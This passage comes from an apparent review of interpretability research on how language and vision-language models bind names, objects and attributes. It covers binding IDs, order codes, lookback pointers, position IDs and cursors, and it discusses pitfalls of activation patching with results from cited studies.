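In most images, each object has its own location, so a patch that moves an object's identity usually moves its location too. The basic control is to shuffle the locations across many pairs. In text, an experimenter can change the positions directly. Feng and Steinhardt edited the position codes of two names so that the model processed each name as if it were in the other's position, and left the rest of the names' states unchanged. If the model had relied on position to match countries to names, its answers should have switched, but they hardly changed.

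Images need an additional control, because tokens outside an object may also carry information about it. Cui and colleagues exchanged the tokens of two squares, with colours matched so that only order information changed, and the model's answer didn't reliably change to match. It did when they also exchanged the strips of background around the squares. An experimenter who patched only the squares might have concluded that location didn't matter. It is therefore best to patch the object, its background and both together, and compare the results.

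### When the patched state is unnatural

Patching can put a network in a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle.

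They also show that an averaged difference, like the one added to the keys, can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network does not normally use. In their example, a small network classifies a state as A if its score is positive. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and passes on only positive results, so it outputs zero for all four states. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first state of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network then classifies the state as A, but only because of this unit, which plays no part in classifying natural A states.

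Measuring how far a patched state is from natural ones doesn't reliably catch such cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) modified four language models by adding units designed to stay inactive on every test sentence and respond only to unnatural states. They then checked which successful interventions depended on these units. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying those that did, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the sound ones were.

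A better test measures what happens after the patch. Liu and Chen restricted every later neuron to the range it has when the network gives the same answer naturally, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This identified the misleading cases well when the planted units drove individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

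The danger is greatest with methods that search for an intervention that works. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses training to find the part of a state that, when exchanged, changes the answer as expected. On the pronoun task, between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on the planted units when those units drove neurons out of range. Liu and Chen found hardly any sign of the problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In one task on unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent when they barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. A whole state copied from a real run is therefore safer evidence than an optimised direction, though even a natural state can be out of place in a different context.

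### When several mechanisms do the same job

A network may have both a pointer and a description and need only one of them. Removing the pointer would then leave the answers intact, and an experimenter might conclude that there wasn't one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) controls for this by removing the main mechanism first and then looking for components that have become important in its absence. Cui and colleagues did something similar when they erased the order information from the image-processing part of the model. Patching the squares alone, which had not worked before, now changed the answer when done in the middle layers, where the language part of the model had built its own record of the order.

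Not every apparent backup is one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components which seem to compensate for damage were already working against the removed signal beforehand. Removing the signal takes away what they were opposing, which can look like a repair. They found that the response of most such components follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

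where λ is the strength of the intervention and γ is the same with or without the damage. Removing a mechanism by degrees can therefore help to tell the two apart. A counterweight should respond in proportion from the start, whereas a backup that takes over only after a failure should show a bend.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of patching even a single component includes its interactions with other components, which grow with the distance between the original and patched states. This is a weakness of the worked test, because its two clips differ in every colour and place. They have to differ that much for each mechanism to produce a different reply, so the experimenter should follow up with pairs that differ in one respect, such as the two clips that differ only in which black circle flashes.

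Any of these patches might also change the answers by disrupting the network in general. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads shows how much of the effect is due to disruption. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) recommends drawing the random heads many times from the same depth in the network. The comparison should also use new examples, because heads selected for a large effect will tend to show one on the examples used to select them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* chose its heads on 300 pairs of runs and reported results on 500 others.

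## How language models retrieve entities from a text

Text suits these tests well because an experimenter can change one word and leave the rest alone. Suppose a language model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" To answer "Ann", it must have recorded that Ann goes with pie and not with jam, which is the binding problem again. It then has to find her name in the text. It could search for the name paired with pie, which would be retrieval by description, or go to the second name, which would be retrieval by a location code.

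Researchers first found that models mark each pair with something like an arbitrary tag, even though a description would be enough here because the two names differ. They later found that the tags follow the order of the text, and more recently that order is only one of three things the models use.

### Binding IDs

The simplest solution would be to store the name "Ann" in the model's internal state at the word "pie". Feng and Steinhardt found a less direct solution in LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta. In the example, the state at "Ann" would contain a vector that marks it as part of the second pair, and the state at "pie" would contain a matching vector:

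state at "Ann" = f(Ann) + b_name(2)

state at "pie" = f(pie) + b_food(2)

Feng and Steinhardt call these vectors binding IDs. The model answers by looking for the item whose ID matches that of the item in the question. The formula has the same form as the key made of content c and index b, and its index depends on the pair's number but not on the words in the pair.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by copying states between texts. Suppose the model also reads "Tom loves ale, Sue loves figs", and an experimenter copies the state at "figs" over the state at "pie", holding the other states fixed. If the state at "figs" contained the name "Sue", the model could no longer connect it to Ann. If it contained only the ID of the second pair, the model should now answer that Ann loves figs. In their experiments, which used people and countries, the model behaved as if the states contained only IDs.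 When they copied a name and its country together, the model paired the new name with the new country. It gave all the answers roughly equal probability when asked about the old name.

In the experiments from the previous section, exchanging only the names' IDs or only the countries' IDs reduced accuracy on the original pairings from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Exchanging both left accuracy at 97 per cent or higher.

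If the IDs don't depend on content, they should also work in texts about something else. Feng and Steinhardt took texts with three people and three countries and replaced the differences between the IDs with differences estimated from various kinds of text. Accuracy was 88 per cent with IDs from the same kind of text, 80 per cent with IDs from texts about people and foods, and 71 per cent with IDs from texts about coloured shapes. It fell to 47 per cent with IDs from texts that paired people with whole biographies, but random vectors gave 31 per cent, about the same as guessing.

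Feng and Steinhardt also had evidence that the IDs don't depend on text position. In one kind of text, all the names came before all the countries, so no name stood next to its own country, and IDs from these texts still gave 87 per cent. When they edited the position codes of two names, the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a slightly larger effect, because the model favoured whichever country came later, regardless of whom the question was about. But they changed the positions only after the model had written the IDs. The experiment shows that the model doesn't go by position when it answers, but it might still have used the order of the pairs to choose the IDs.

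Some kinds of binding don't use IDs. In a multiple-choice task where the answer options came before the question, the model tulu-13b had to connect each option with its letter. Two texts assigned the letters A and C to "Positive" and "Negative" in opposite ways. Copying the states at the end of each option from one text to the other almost completely switched the model's choice of letters, even though the words there were the same in both texts. So the state at the end of each option seems to contain the letter itself, a kind of direct storage that didn't appear with the names and countries.

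In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt also gave two pairs various mixtures of the ID vectors they had found. Most mixtures worked as IDs if the two pairs' IDs were far enough apart. When the IDs were close together, the model got about half the answers right, no better than guessing. The IDs are therefore points in a continuous space, and a model may confuse pairs with nearby IDs when a long list puts many IDs in that space.

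### The order of mention

Binding requires only that the two members of a pair have matching IDs and that other pairs have different ones. If the IDs were effectively random, as Wattenberg and Viégas suggest is possible, an ID would not indicate where its pair appears in the text.

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) present evidence that the IDs do reflect order. They gave Llama2-7B texts that placed seven objects in seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and asked what was in one of the boxes. They recorded the model's state at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the states lay along one direction in the order the text mentioned the boxes.

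Pushing a state along that direction changed the answer. In one text, the boxes contained coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the question was about the box with the coffee. After one step, the model answered "stone", and after two, "map". Three steps should have given "coat" but gave "map" again, and four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step may fall short of the next range or jump over it.

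Order of mention is easy to confuse with position in the text, since the second box usually comes about the same number of words after the first. To separate them, Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which moves every box later without changing the order. The values along the direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. This agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that word position matters little, but it also shows that the codes aren't arbitrary. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", Ann would have the code of the second name even if the text began with a long preface.

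Dai and colleagues also tested whether the code depends on a relation between the items. They rewrote the texts to say that an apple and Box E were somewhere around, without saying that one was in the other. The order values of objects and boxes were still strongly correlated, though slightly less than before. So the model seems to number things as it reads, and it can use the numbers for binding because things that belong together tend to have similar numbers.

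*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also finds a subspace of the internal states that carries information about which entity goes with which attribute. Steering the states within that subspace changed the model's answers, even on texts that had been shuffled or otherwise perturbed. The subspace apparently reflects what a text says even when this goes against a stereotype, as when a text implies that a CEO is a woman. The results on shuffled texts suggest that the earlier results don't depend on one fixed arrangement of the text. But they don't show that the code is independent of order, because a model that numbers items as it reads would number a shuffled text afresh, using the same subspace.

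### Addresses, pointers and lookbacks

Dai and colleagues recorded only the states in the question, so they couldn't show how the model uses the order code to reach the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one character believes a container holds.

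They describe a pattern they call a lookback, in which the model makes two copies of a piece of information, such as the order code "second". One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token, next to the payload, which is other information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the model needs the payload, an attention head at the later token forms a query from the pointer. The query matches the key formed from the address, and the head brings the payload to the later token.

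To answer "Who loves pie?", such a model would need two lookbacks. The first would use the pie in the question to find the pie in the text and bring back the code "second". The next would use that code as a pointer to the second name and bring back "Ann". Storing addresses in advance makes sense because a language model processes the text before the question. When it processes "Ann loves pie", it has no information yet about whether the question will involve Ann, pie, or neither.

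To test the second step, Prakash and colleagues patched the state at the last token of the question from one story into another. In the receiving story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. The other story had different drinks, and its answer was tea, which came first. If the patched state contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the code "first", the model should output "beer", which is wrong for the receiving story and doesn't occur in the other one. The model output "beer" when they patched any layer from 34 to 52, and "tea" from layer 56 on. So the model holds a pointer for about twenty layers, then follows it and holds the answer instead.

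They found the addresses by changing the order of the sentences. In the example, one could replace the state at "pie" in the original text with the state at "pie" from "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", and do the same for "jam". The words don't change, but "pie" now has the code "first" and "jam" the code "second". Asked what Ann loves, the model should output "jam", because Ann's code is still "second". In the stories, the corresponding exchange switched the drinks in the model's answers, most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

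The pointer and the address must match. This is easiest to see in stories that also state whether one character can see the other. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates another code for the sentence stating this, then uses it to look up what the observed character did. They patched states from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which she could not. Between layers 24 and 31, patching only the sentence or only the question and answer had little effect, but patching both changed the model's answer. This would be expected if patching one end leaves a pointer without a matching address.

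The evidence for lookbacks comes from experiments that each used 80 stories, all of which the model answered correctly without patching. It also includes similar tests on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Every story has only two characters and two drinks, so the order code only has to distinguish "first" from "second".

### Three ways to find Ann

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three mechanisms:

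- The positional mechanism uses the place of the group in the list. In the example, it finds that pie is in the second group and returns the second name.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. It keeps "pie" and returns whatever the text pairs with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses the answer word itself. It keeps a state derived from "Ann" and searches the text for "Ann".

The reflexive mechanism uses information copied from "Ann" to find "Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain the need for it by the mask that stops tokens from reading later ones. Because "pie" comes after "Ann", the state at "Ann" can't record that she loves pie, and a search for "pie" can't lead directly to "Ann". But the state at "pie" can include a copy of something from "Ann". When the question mentions pie, the model can fetch that copy from the first "pie", carry it to the last token, and use it to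 find "Ann". If the question is "What does Ann love?", the model doesn't need this extra step, because the state at "pie" can already include her name.

In an ordinary question, the three mechanisms all lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the last token's state from one text into another in which each mechanism would lead somewhere else. Extending the example to four pairs gives a test of the same kind:

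- Source: "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie, Joe loves ale, Tim loves tea. Who loves pie?"
- Target: "Ann loves jam, Pete loves ale, Joe loves pie, Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?"

| What the patched state holds | What the model looks for in the target | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional: "second" | The second name | Pete |
| Lexical: "pie" | The name paired with pie | Joe |
| Reflexive: "Ann" | The name "Ann" | Ann |
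| Nothing that the model uses | The name paired with tea | Tim |

The same general pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. It also appeared in two of those models, gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it, on all ten tasks in the study, most of which had three items per group, such as a person, a kind of music and an instrument. The pattern therefore probably isn't a quirk of one model or one kind of sentence.

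With 20 groups, the patched position almost entirely determined the answer when it was at the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers when it was in the middle. There the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and the balance between them depended on where the wanted word stood in its group. The model used the reflexive mechanism if the word came first, as "Ann" does in the example, mainly the lexical one if it came last, and both if it came in the middle of its group.

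The patch deliberately sets the mechanisms against each other, so the 20 per cent doesn't measure how often models answer ordinary questions correctly. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer the two shared. The figure also understates the effect of position, because it counts only answers from exactly the patched place. Many of the answers that fitted none of the mechanisms came from nearby places. The earlier formula for attention weights predicts this kind of mistake when a query relies on an index whose neighbouring values are similar.

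### Why longer lists are harder

Position worked less well in the middle of the list as the number of groups rose from 3 to 20. Adding groups also made the text longer, so either change might have been the cause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with sentences that mention no relevant entities, until every text was as long as the one with 20 groups. The results still depended mostly on the number of groups.

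The order codes become harder to tell apart in the middle of a list. A linear probe could easily read the first and last places from the internal states, but the states for the middle places overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list. Feng and Steinhardt saw something similar when they placed two IDs close together. The overlap explains why studies with two or three pairs could account for the answers by position alone, since a list that short has at most one middle place.

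In very long texts, however, with up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, or about 10,000 in all, the lexical mechanism became weaker. The positional mechanism had slightly more influence but was less precise. Apart from the first group, there was almost no usable information about position in the first half of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text, but they tested the longest texts on lists of objects in boxes, not on ordinary prose.

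### Adding the mechanisms together

To find out whether three mechanisms are enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a small model that predicts how the language model will answer after a patch. For each group i, it computes a score

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms lead to groups p, l and r respectively. N is a normal distribution centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref also depend on the group. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

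In an invented example, w_pos is 10 and the list has 20 groups. For the first group, σ is 0.5, so the curve is narrow and position alone gives that group 99 per cent of the probability. For the tenth group, σ is 2, and position alone gives it only 17 per cent, with 13 per cent each for the ninth and eleventh groups. If the lexical mechanism also leads to the tenth group and adds 4 to its score, its probability rises to 92 per cent. An imprecise positional signal is therefore not much of a problem as long as another mechanism leads to the same group.

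Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights to data from gemma-2-2b-it and tested the result on combinations of p, l and r that they had left out. They scored it by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 if two probability distributions are identical and 0 if they have no outcomes in common. Here are some of the scores on the music task, for questions about the first and the last item of a group:

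| Version of the model | First item | Last item |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The reported 95 per cent agreement is the full model's average score, not the share of answers that the formula gets right. The bottom row shows that guessing with no information scores nearly 0.5 on this scale. An account based on exact position scores slightly lower because it assigns all the probability to one answer, which is often wrong. Giving the positional mechanism a single exact place, while keeping the other two mechanisms, lowers the score to about 0.85, so the blur in position is a real part of how the language model behaves.

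Each distribution was also an average over 150 patched runs, which smooths out the peculiarities of individual texts. The formula therefore predicts the model's general tendency rather than its answer in a given case. It also leaves out some interactions. For example, the lexical mechanism has more influence when it leads to a group close to the one that position favours, and less when it leads to a group close to the reflexive mechanism's. A plain sum still fits well, which suggests that these interactions are small on average. Fits for qwen2.5-7b-it, and for a task about sports, were almost as good.

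### Which of these states are pointers?

The order code can reasonably be called a pointer to a place in the text. The experiment with tea and beer shows that the code doesn't contain the word it leads to, and that following it returns whatever word is at that place in the story that receives it. Two identical words in different groups would have different codes. Because nothing in a text moves after the model has read it, the code keeps referring to the same place. It is like the address of the seventeenth token, except that it gives the position of a group instead of a token and becomes imprecise in the middle of a long list.

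It is less clear that the code is a pointer to Ann, rather than to the place where the text mentions her. Prakash and colleagues find that when a question mentions a character again, the new mention receives a copy of the character's order code, so in that sense the code follows her from one mention to the next. But the model presumably has to recognise her name to select which code to copy, which limits how well it can track her. Like Pylyshyn's magnet, the code can still depend on a property without describing it.

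The lexical mechanism retrieves by description. It stores "pie" and retrieves whatever is paired with that word, so if a different person loved pie, it would retrieve that person instead. When the word from the source text's question doesn't occur in the target text, the mechanism finds no match, and the model relies instead on its imprecise representation of position.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the reflexive mechanism as a direct pointer, and the term has some merit. The earlier test with the missing word "cod" showed that the state isn't yet the answer. The researchers also patched the state into a text that did contain the answer word, but blocked the last token from reading that word. Again the model didn't give that answer. One layer later, when the model had already retrieved the word, the block made no difference. The model therefore has to use the state to retrieve the word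 from the text.

By the four criteria, though, the reflexive state looks more like a description. It depends on content, since a state derived from "Ann" differs from one derived from "Sue". It also doesn't persist if the word changes. If an experimenter replaced "Ann" with "Sue" at the same place in the text, a pointer to that place would return "Sue", but the reflexive state would match nothing. It does survive a change of place. In the four-pair test, it still matches "Ann" even though the name has moved from second place to first. The order code, by contrast, survives a change of word but not a change of place.

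An attention head that retrieves "Ann" is matching a description, even though "Ann" is a name. The head selects a token whose key matches its query, and which word the token is counts as one of the token's properties. A defender of the term "pointer" could cite Kripke, who held that a name would refer to the same person even if she had been different. A state that stores only Ann's name does leave out what she is like, but it still describes the token to be retrieved. The mechanism also works the same way for "pie" and "jam", which aren't names of individuals.

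Duplicate names would be the best test, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues used distinct words in every list. Repeating a name wouldn't be enough, since a model that found the wrong Ann would still answer "Ann". The text would have to say different things about each of them, such as that Ann from Rome loves jam and Ann from Oslo loves pie, and that Ann from Rome plays the piano and Ann from Oslo plays the violin. If asked what the Ann who loves jam plays, a model that retrieved only the word "Ann" couldn't tell which instrument to name.

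Feng and Steinhardt tested a model on texts about people, countries and hobbies, in which Carol from Italy has one hobby and Carol from Japan has another. The model answered questions about the hobbies almost perfectly, and exchanging the IDs of the countries switched the hobbies in its answers. But every question included the country, so the model could have found the right hobby without distinguishing the two Carols.

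The experiments also leave open whether any of these states would lead to a property that had changed, because each text states who has or loves what only once. If the example went on to say that Ann now prefers jam, the order code "second" would still lead to the old pair, as in the earlier case of the repainted disc. To give the right answer, the model would have to point to the later sentence or combine the two sentences, and an order code for the first mention doesn't identify which sentence is the latest.

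## How vision-language models pick out objects in still images

Language models can number the things in a text because the text mentions them one after another. The objects in a picture don't come in any order, so a vision-language model needs another kind of index to keep each object's features together. The evidence so far suggests that it uses each object's position in the image. The words of a question select a position, and the model then retrieves the features there.

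In the models in these studies, an image encoder turns the picture into image tokens, and a language model reads those tokens before the words of the question. The attention mask stops the image tokens from attending to later words, so they can't contain any information about the question. The model can match the word "star" to a star in the picture only at that word's position or a later one, where attention heads can read from the image tokens.

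### Position IDs

Assouel and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B images of coloured shapes, each with a caption that left out one shape, such as "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". The model had to finish the caption, for example with "green triangle". This required finding the shapes the caption mentions, identifying the missing one, and describing it.

At layer 19, the states at the caption's last token fell into separate groups according to the missing shape's place, while its colour and shape made no visible difference. At layer 27, colour and shape separated the groups and place didn't. The model therefore seems to work out where the missing shape is before it retrieves what the shape looks like. Assouel and colleagues call the location code a position ID. By patching single heads, they found three groups of heads that use it:

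| Heads | Token where they work | Layers | What they return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | The words for an object in the caption | 12–16 | That object's position ID |
| ID selection | The last token | 18–19 | The missing object's position ID |
| Feature retrieval | The last token | 20–27 | The missing object's colour and shape |

They found the first two groups with the pairs of images described earlier, in which the same two objects swap places. Suppose the caption mentions an orange triangle but not a purple one. Copying the output of an ID selection head from one image to the other pushes the model towards answering "orange". If that output referred to the purple triangle itself, copying it would not change the answer, so it must refer to a place.

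If the feature retrieval heads find an object by its position ID, the ID should be in the keys of the image tokens. Assouel and colleagues tested this with four objects in a two-by-two grid, each with its own colour and shape and covering four image tokens. They swapped the IDs of two objects by adding and subtracting averaged key differences, as described earlier, and asked the model for the colour of one of them. The model gave the other object's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which two positions were swapped. For this result, they edited layers 21 to 28, where the feature retrieval heads are. The swap was far less effective in earlier layers alone or in all layers at once.

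Before a head can use a position ID in its query, the ID has to get from the image to the text. Swapping the IDs in the values of the image tokens, at layers 5 to 15, also had a clear effect on the answers. This suggests that heads at the caption's words first match the image by content and retrieve a position ID, and that later heads match the image by position ID and retrieve a colour. This closely resembles the lookback in language models, with a place in the image as the address.

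The newest version of the paper by Assouel and colleagues covers seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The key exchange worked well in the six models for which they report it, but they shifted the keys by twice the average difference, which takes them further from natural keys. They edited the keys before the model applied its built-in rotation for position, so the effect doesn't come from changing that rotation. They also made photorealistic images of two coloured animals and exchanged the position IDs in each of the three groups of heads. In all seven models, this switched which animal's colour the model named in more than 79 per cent of cases. That figure is probably a little high, because it comes from the best of many settings for edit strength and number of heads.

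It is still unclear how much of this the models had to learn. They may derive position IDs from their built-in position encodings, as Assouel and colleagues concede. But each encoding belongs to a single patch, so the model must somehow give the several patches of one object a common ID.

### Places relative to other objects

Assouel and colleagues tested whether position IDs encode an object's absolute position, such as the centre of the image, or its relative position, such as the bottom right of a group. They filled one two-by-two corner of a three-by-three grid with objects at a time. The centre cell belongs to all four corners, so an object there keeps its absolute position while its position in the group changes. In the Qwen models, the states at the last token clearly followed the relative position. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA models.

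Unlike the location codes considered earlier, a relative code stays the same when all the objects shift to the right together. But if a disc's code is "second from the left" and a new disc appears at the left end of the row, the original disc becomes third without moving or changing. A state that still held the old code would then lead to the original disc's neighbour.

Position IDs also seem to have an order. When Assouel and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-7B to list four objects in a two-by-two grid, it always went from left to right and top to bottom. When the objects were scattered, it only tended to do so. When the researchers swapped the ID of the first object in the list with another object's, the model named the other object first every time.

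### Why shared features cause mistakes

Vision-language models make more binding errors when the objects in an image share colours and shapes. In one version of the caption task, nine objects either each had their own colour and shape, or were the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes. In another version, there were 16 objects, either chosen from nine colours and nine shapes or made up of all the combinations of four colours and four shapes. Qwen2-VL-7B had these scores:

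| Objects | Little overlap | Much overlap | Much overlap, after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

Accuracy fell with more objects and with more overlap, but the table doesn't fully separate the two causes. With 16 objects and only nine colours, some objects share a colour even in the version with little overlap.

Both effects would follow if the model finds the objects in the caption by description. In the earlier example with three discs, an item that fitted the query completely scored 4, and one that shared only its shape scored 2. Suppose the query is now for a red square, and objects that are neither red nor square score 0. If nothing else in the image is red or square, the red square gets 87 per cent of the weight among nine objects and 78 per cent among 16. If the nine objects are instead all the combinations of three colours and three shapes,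 four of them share one feature with the red square, and its weight falls to 62 per cent. With four colours and four shapes, six of the 16 objects share one feature with it, and its weight falls to 51 per cent. The head then returns an average of several position IDs, in which the right one counts for less.

The measurements fit this account. The states encoded location less clearly when the objects overlapped, both at the words of the caption and at its last token. As described earlier, Haputhanthri and colleagues also found that the weight went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

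For the last column of the table, Assouel and colleagues replaced the model's state at layer 18 of the last token with an average from images with little overlap in which the missing object had been in the same place. This recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which they take as causal evidence that poor position IDs contribute to binding errors. However, the patch also supplies the location of the right answer, so it would help whatever had made the model choose the wrong place. The result shows that many of the errors arise before the model reads the object's features, but not that interference between similar objects causes them.

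In the newest version, Assouel and colleagues tested four other models, replacing only the outputs of the ID selection heads. The last column below shows what share of the lost accuracy this recovered.

| Model | Little overlap | Much overlap | Much overlap, after patching | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
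| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

They conclude that binding errors can be traced directly to failures of these mechanisms. The figures support a weaker claim, since the patch fails to recover at least half of the lost accuracy in every model. Some of the remaining errors may come from the patch itself, because its position ID is averaged from images that the model also finds hard, and so is not very precise. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which benefited least from the patch, was also the least accurate when there was little overlap.

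### From the word "star" to a letter

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* follows the same steps more closely in Qwen3-VL-8B. Each image is a strip of four panels, and each panel contains a shape with a letter inside it. The model has to say which letter is inside a given shape. Here is a pair of strips of the kind the researchers used:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
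| Source | Circle, A | Star, B | Heart, C | Square, D | Star | B |
| Target | Heart, E | Circle, F | Square, G | Star, H | Heart | E |

A patch from the source into the target can have five outcomes. If it transfers the request for a star, the model finds the target's own star and outputs H. If it transfers the source's layout, the model looks for the heart in panel 3, where the source has one, and outputs G. If it transfers the location the source's question led to, panel 2, the model outputs F. If it transfers the finished answer, the model outputs B, and if it has no effect, the output remains E.

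The researchers first patched heads at the shape word in the question. Sixteen heads in layers 15 to 21 had the largest effect, and the researchers call these "binding heads". The table shows their results using the letters from the example.

| What they patched at the shape word | Answer in the example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | H, the target's star | 81.0% |
| Image keys that 8 heads read | G, where the source has its heart | 83.1% |
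| Queries and image keys together | F, in panel 2 | 95.0% |
| Outputs of the 16 binding heads | F, in panel 2 | 85.9% |
| Image values that the 16 binding heads read | E, unchanged | 95.4% |

Patching the outputs of the same number of random heads moved the answer to panel 2 in at most 0.1 per cent of cases. So the query contains a description, "star", and the output contains the location that fits it. The output doesn't contain the letter, or the source's image values would have changed the answer. The separation isn't perfect, as patching the queries moved the answer to panel 2 in 8.1 per cent of cases, apparently because some of the later binding heads already use the location in their queries.

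The same heads also work for other descriptions. Patching their outputs moved the answer in 96.9 per cent of cases when the question was about "the red circle" among circles of different colours, or about a cat among small drawings. When the question was about "the red star" in a strip that also had a red circle and a blue star, the colour word and the shape word each contributed their part of the description.

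The model gives its answer after a colon at the end of the prompt, so the location has to reach that point from the shape word. Sixteen relay heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, move it there. To check that these heads carry what the binding heads wrote, the researchers patched only the binding heads in one run of the target, then had the relay heads in an otherwise untouched run read the values at the shape word from the patched run. This alone changed the answer to panel 2 in 89.0 per cent of cases. When they kept the binding patch but gave the relay heads the original values, the original answer came back in 99.8 per cent of cases.

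Patching the whole residual stream at the colon shows at which layers the location reaches that token. Up to layer 20, the patch changed almost nothing. Between layers 23 and 29, it transferred the location, most reliably at layer 24, where the model answered F in 78.6 per cent of cases. From layer 30 on, it transferred the source's finished answer, B.

In between, 32 gaze heads use the location in their queries to read the letter from the image. When the researchers held these queries at their original values, the binding patch had no effect in 98.4 per cent of cases. When they let the gaze heads read the source's image values, the model answered A, the letter in panel 1 of the source, in 93.7 per cent of cases.

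However, the model still answered correctly in 88.2 per cent of cases when the researchers blocked the gaze heads from the image, because the tokens between the shape word and the colon had also received information about the letter from the image. Accuracy fell to 2.6 per cent only when they blocked both routes.

### The cursor

A question about "each heart" can have several answers, and the model must track which ones it has given. It would run out of layers if it passed a running record from one answer to the next, so it recomputes its progress from the text it has written. The researchers call the result a cursor.

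They found it by patching the state at a comma in a list into a run that had not yet written anything. The strips now had six panels. In the source, the model had written the letters from panels 2 and 4. The target had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, so that each kind of record would lead to a different heart:

| What the state records | Panel the model should name next |
|---|---|
| A count: two letters written | 3, the third heart |
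| A set: panels 2 and 4 done | 1, the first heart outside the set |
| A position: done as far as panel 4 | 6, the first heart after panel 4 |

At layers 13 to 18, the model named panel 3 in 78 to 91 per cent of cases, so the comma first contains a count. At layer 20, it named panel 6 in 98.4 per cent of cases. At layers 20 and 21, it gave the answer expected from a set in at most 1.2 per cent of cases.

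The cursor comes from the last letter the model wrote. Suppose that letter is T, from panel 3. When the researchers let the binding heads at T read the keys of an image with T in panel 4, the model continued from panel 4 in 84.2 per cent of cases. It never did so when they used random heads. The model therefore tracks its place in the list by locating T in the image, using largely the same heads that locate a heart. When the researchers stopped the comma from reading the last letter, the model repeated that letter in 67.8 per cent of lists.

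This search also uses a description, and two panels may fit it. The model still succeeds when the next heart contains the letter it has just written. A search for the letter alone would find both panels, so either the heads use further information or the model treats the first panel as the one it has already done.

From the cursor, the model usually moves to the nearest heart on the right whose letter it hasn't written. The researchers tested this by supplying the start of the list. When the list began with the letters of the third heart and then the first, the model continued with the second in 95.6 per cent of lists. When it began with the second and then the first, the model skipped the second and continued with the third in 87.2 per cent, so it has some record of earlier answers besides the cursor. This record also depends on the text. When the researchers blocked attention from the comma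 to the second heart's letter, the model wrote that letter again in 52.8 per cent of cases.

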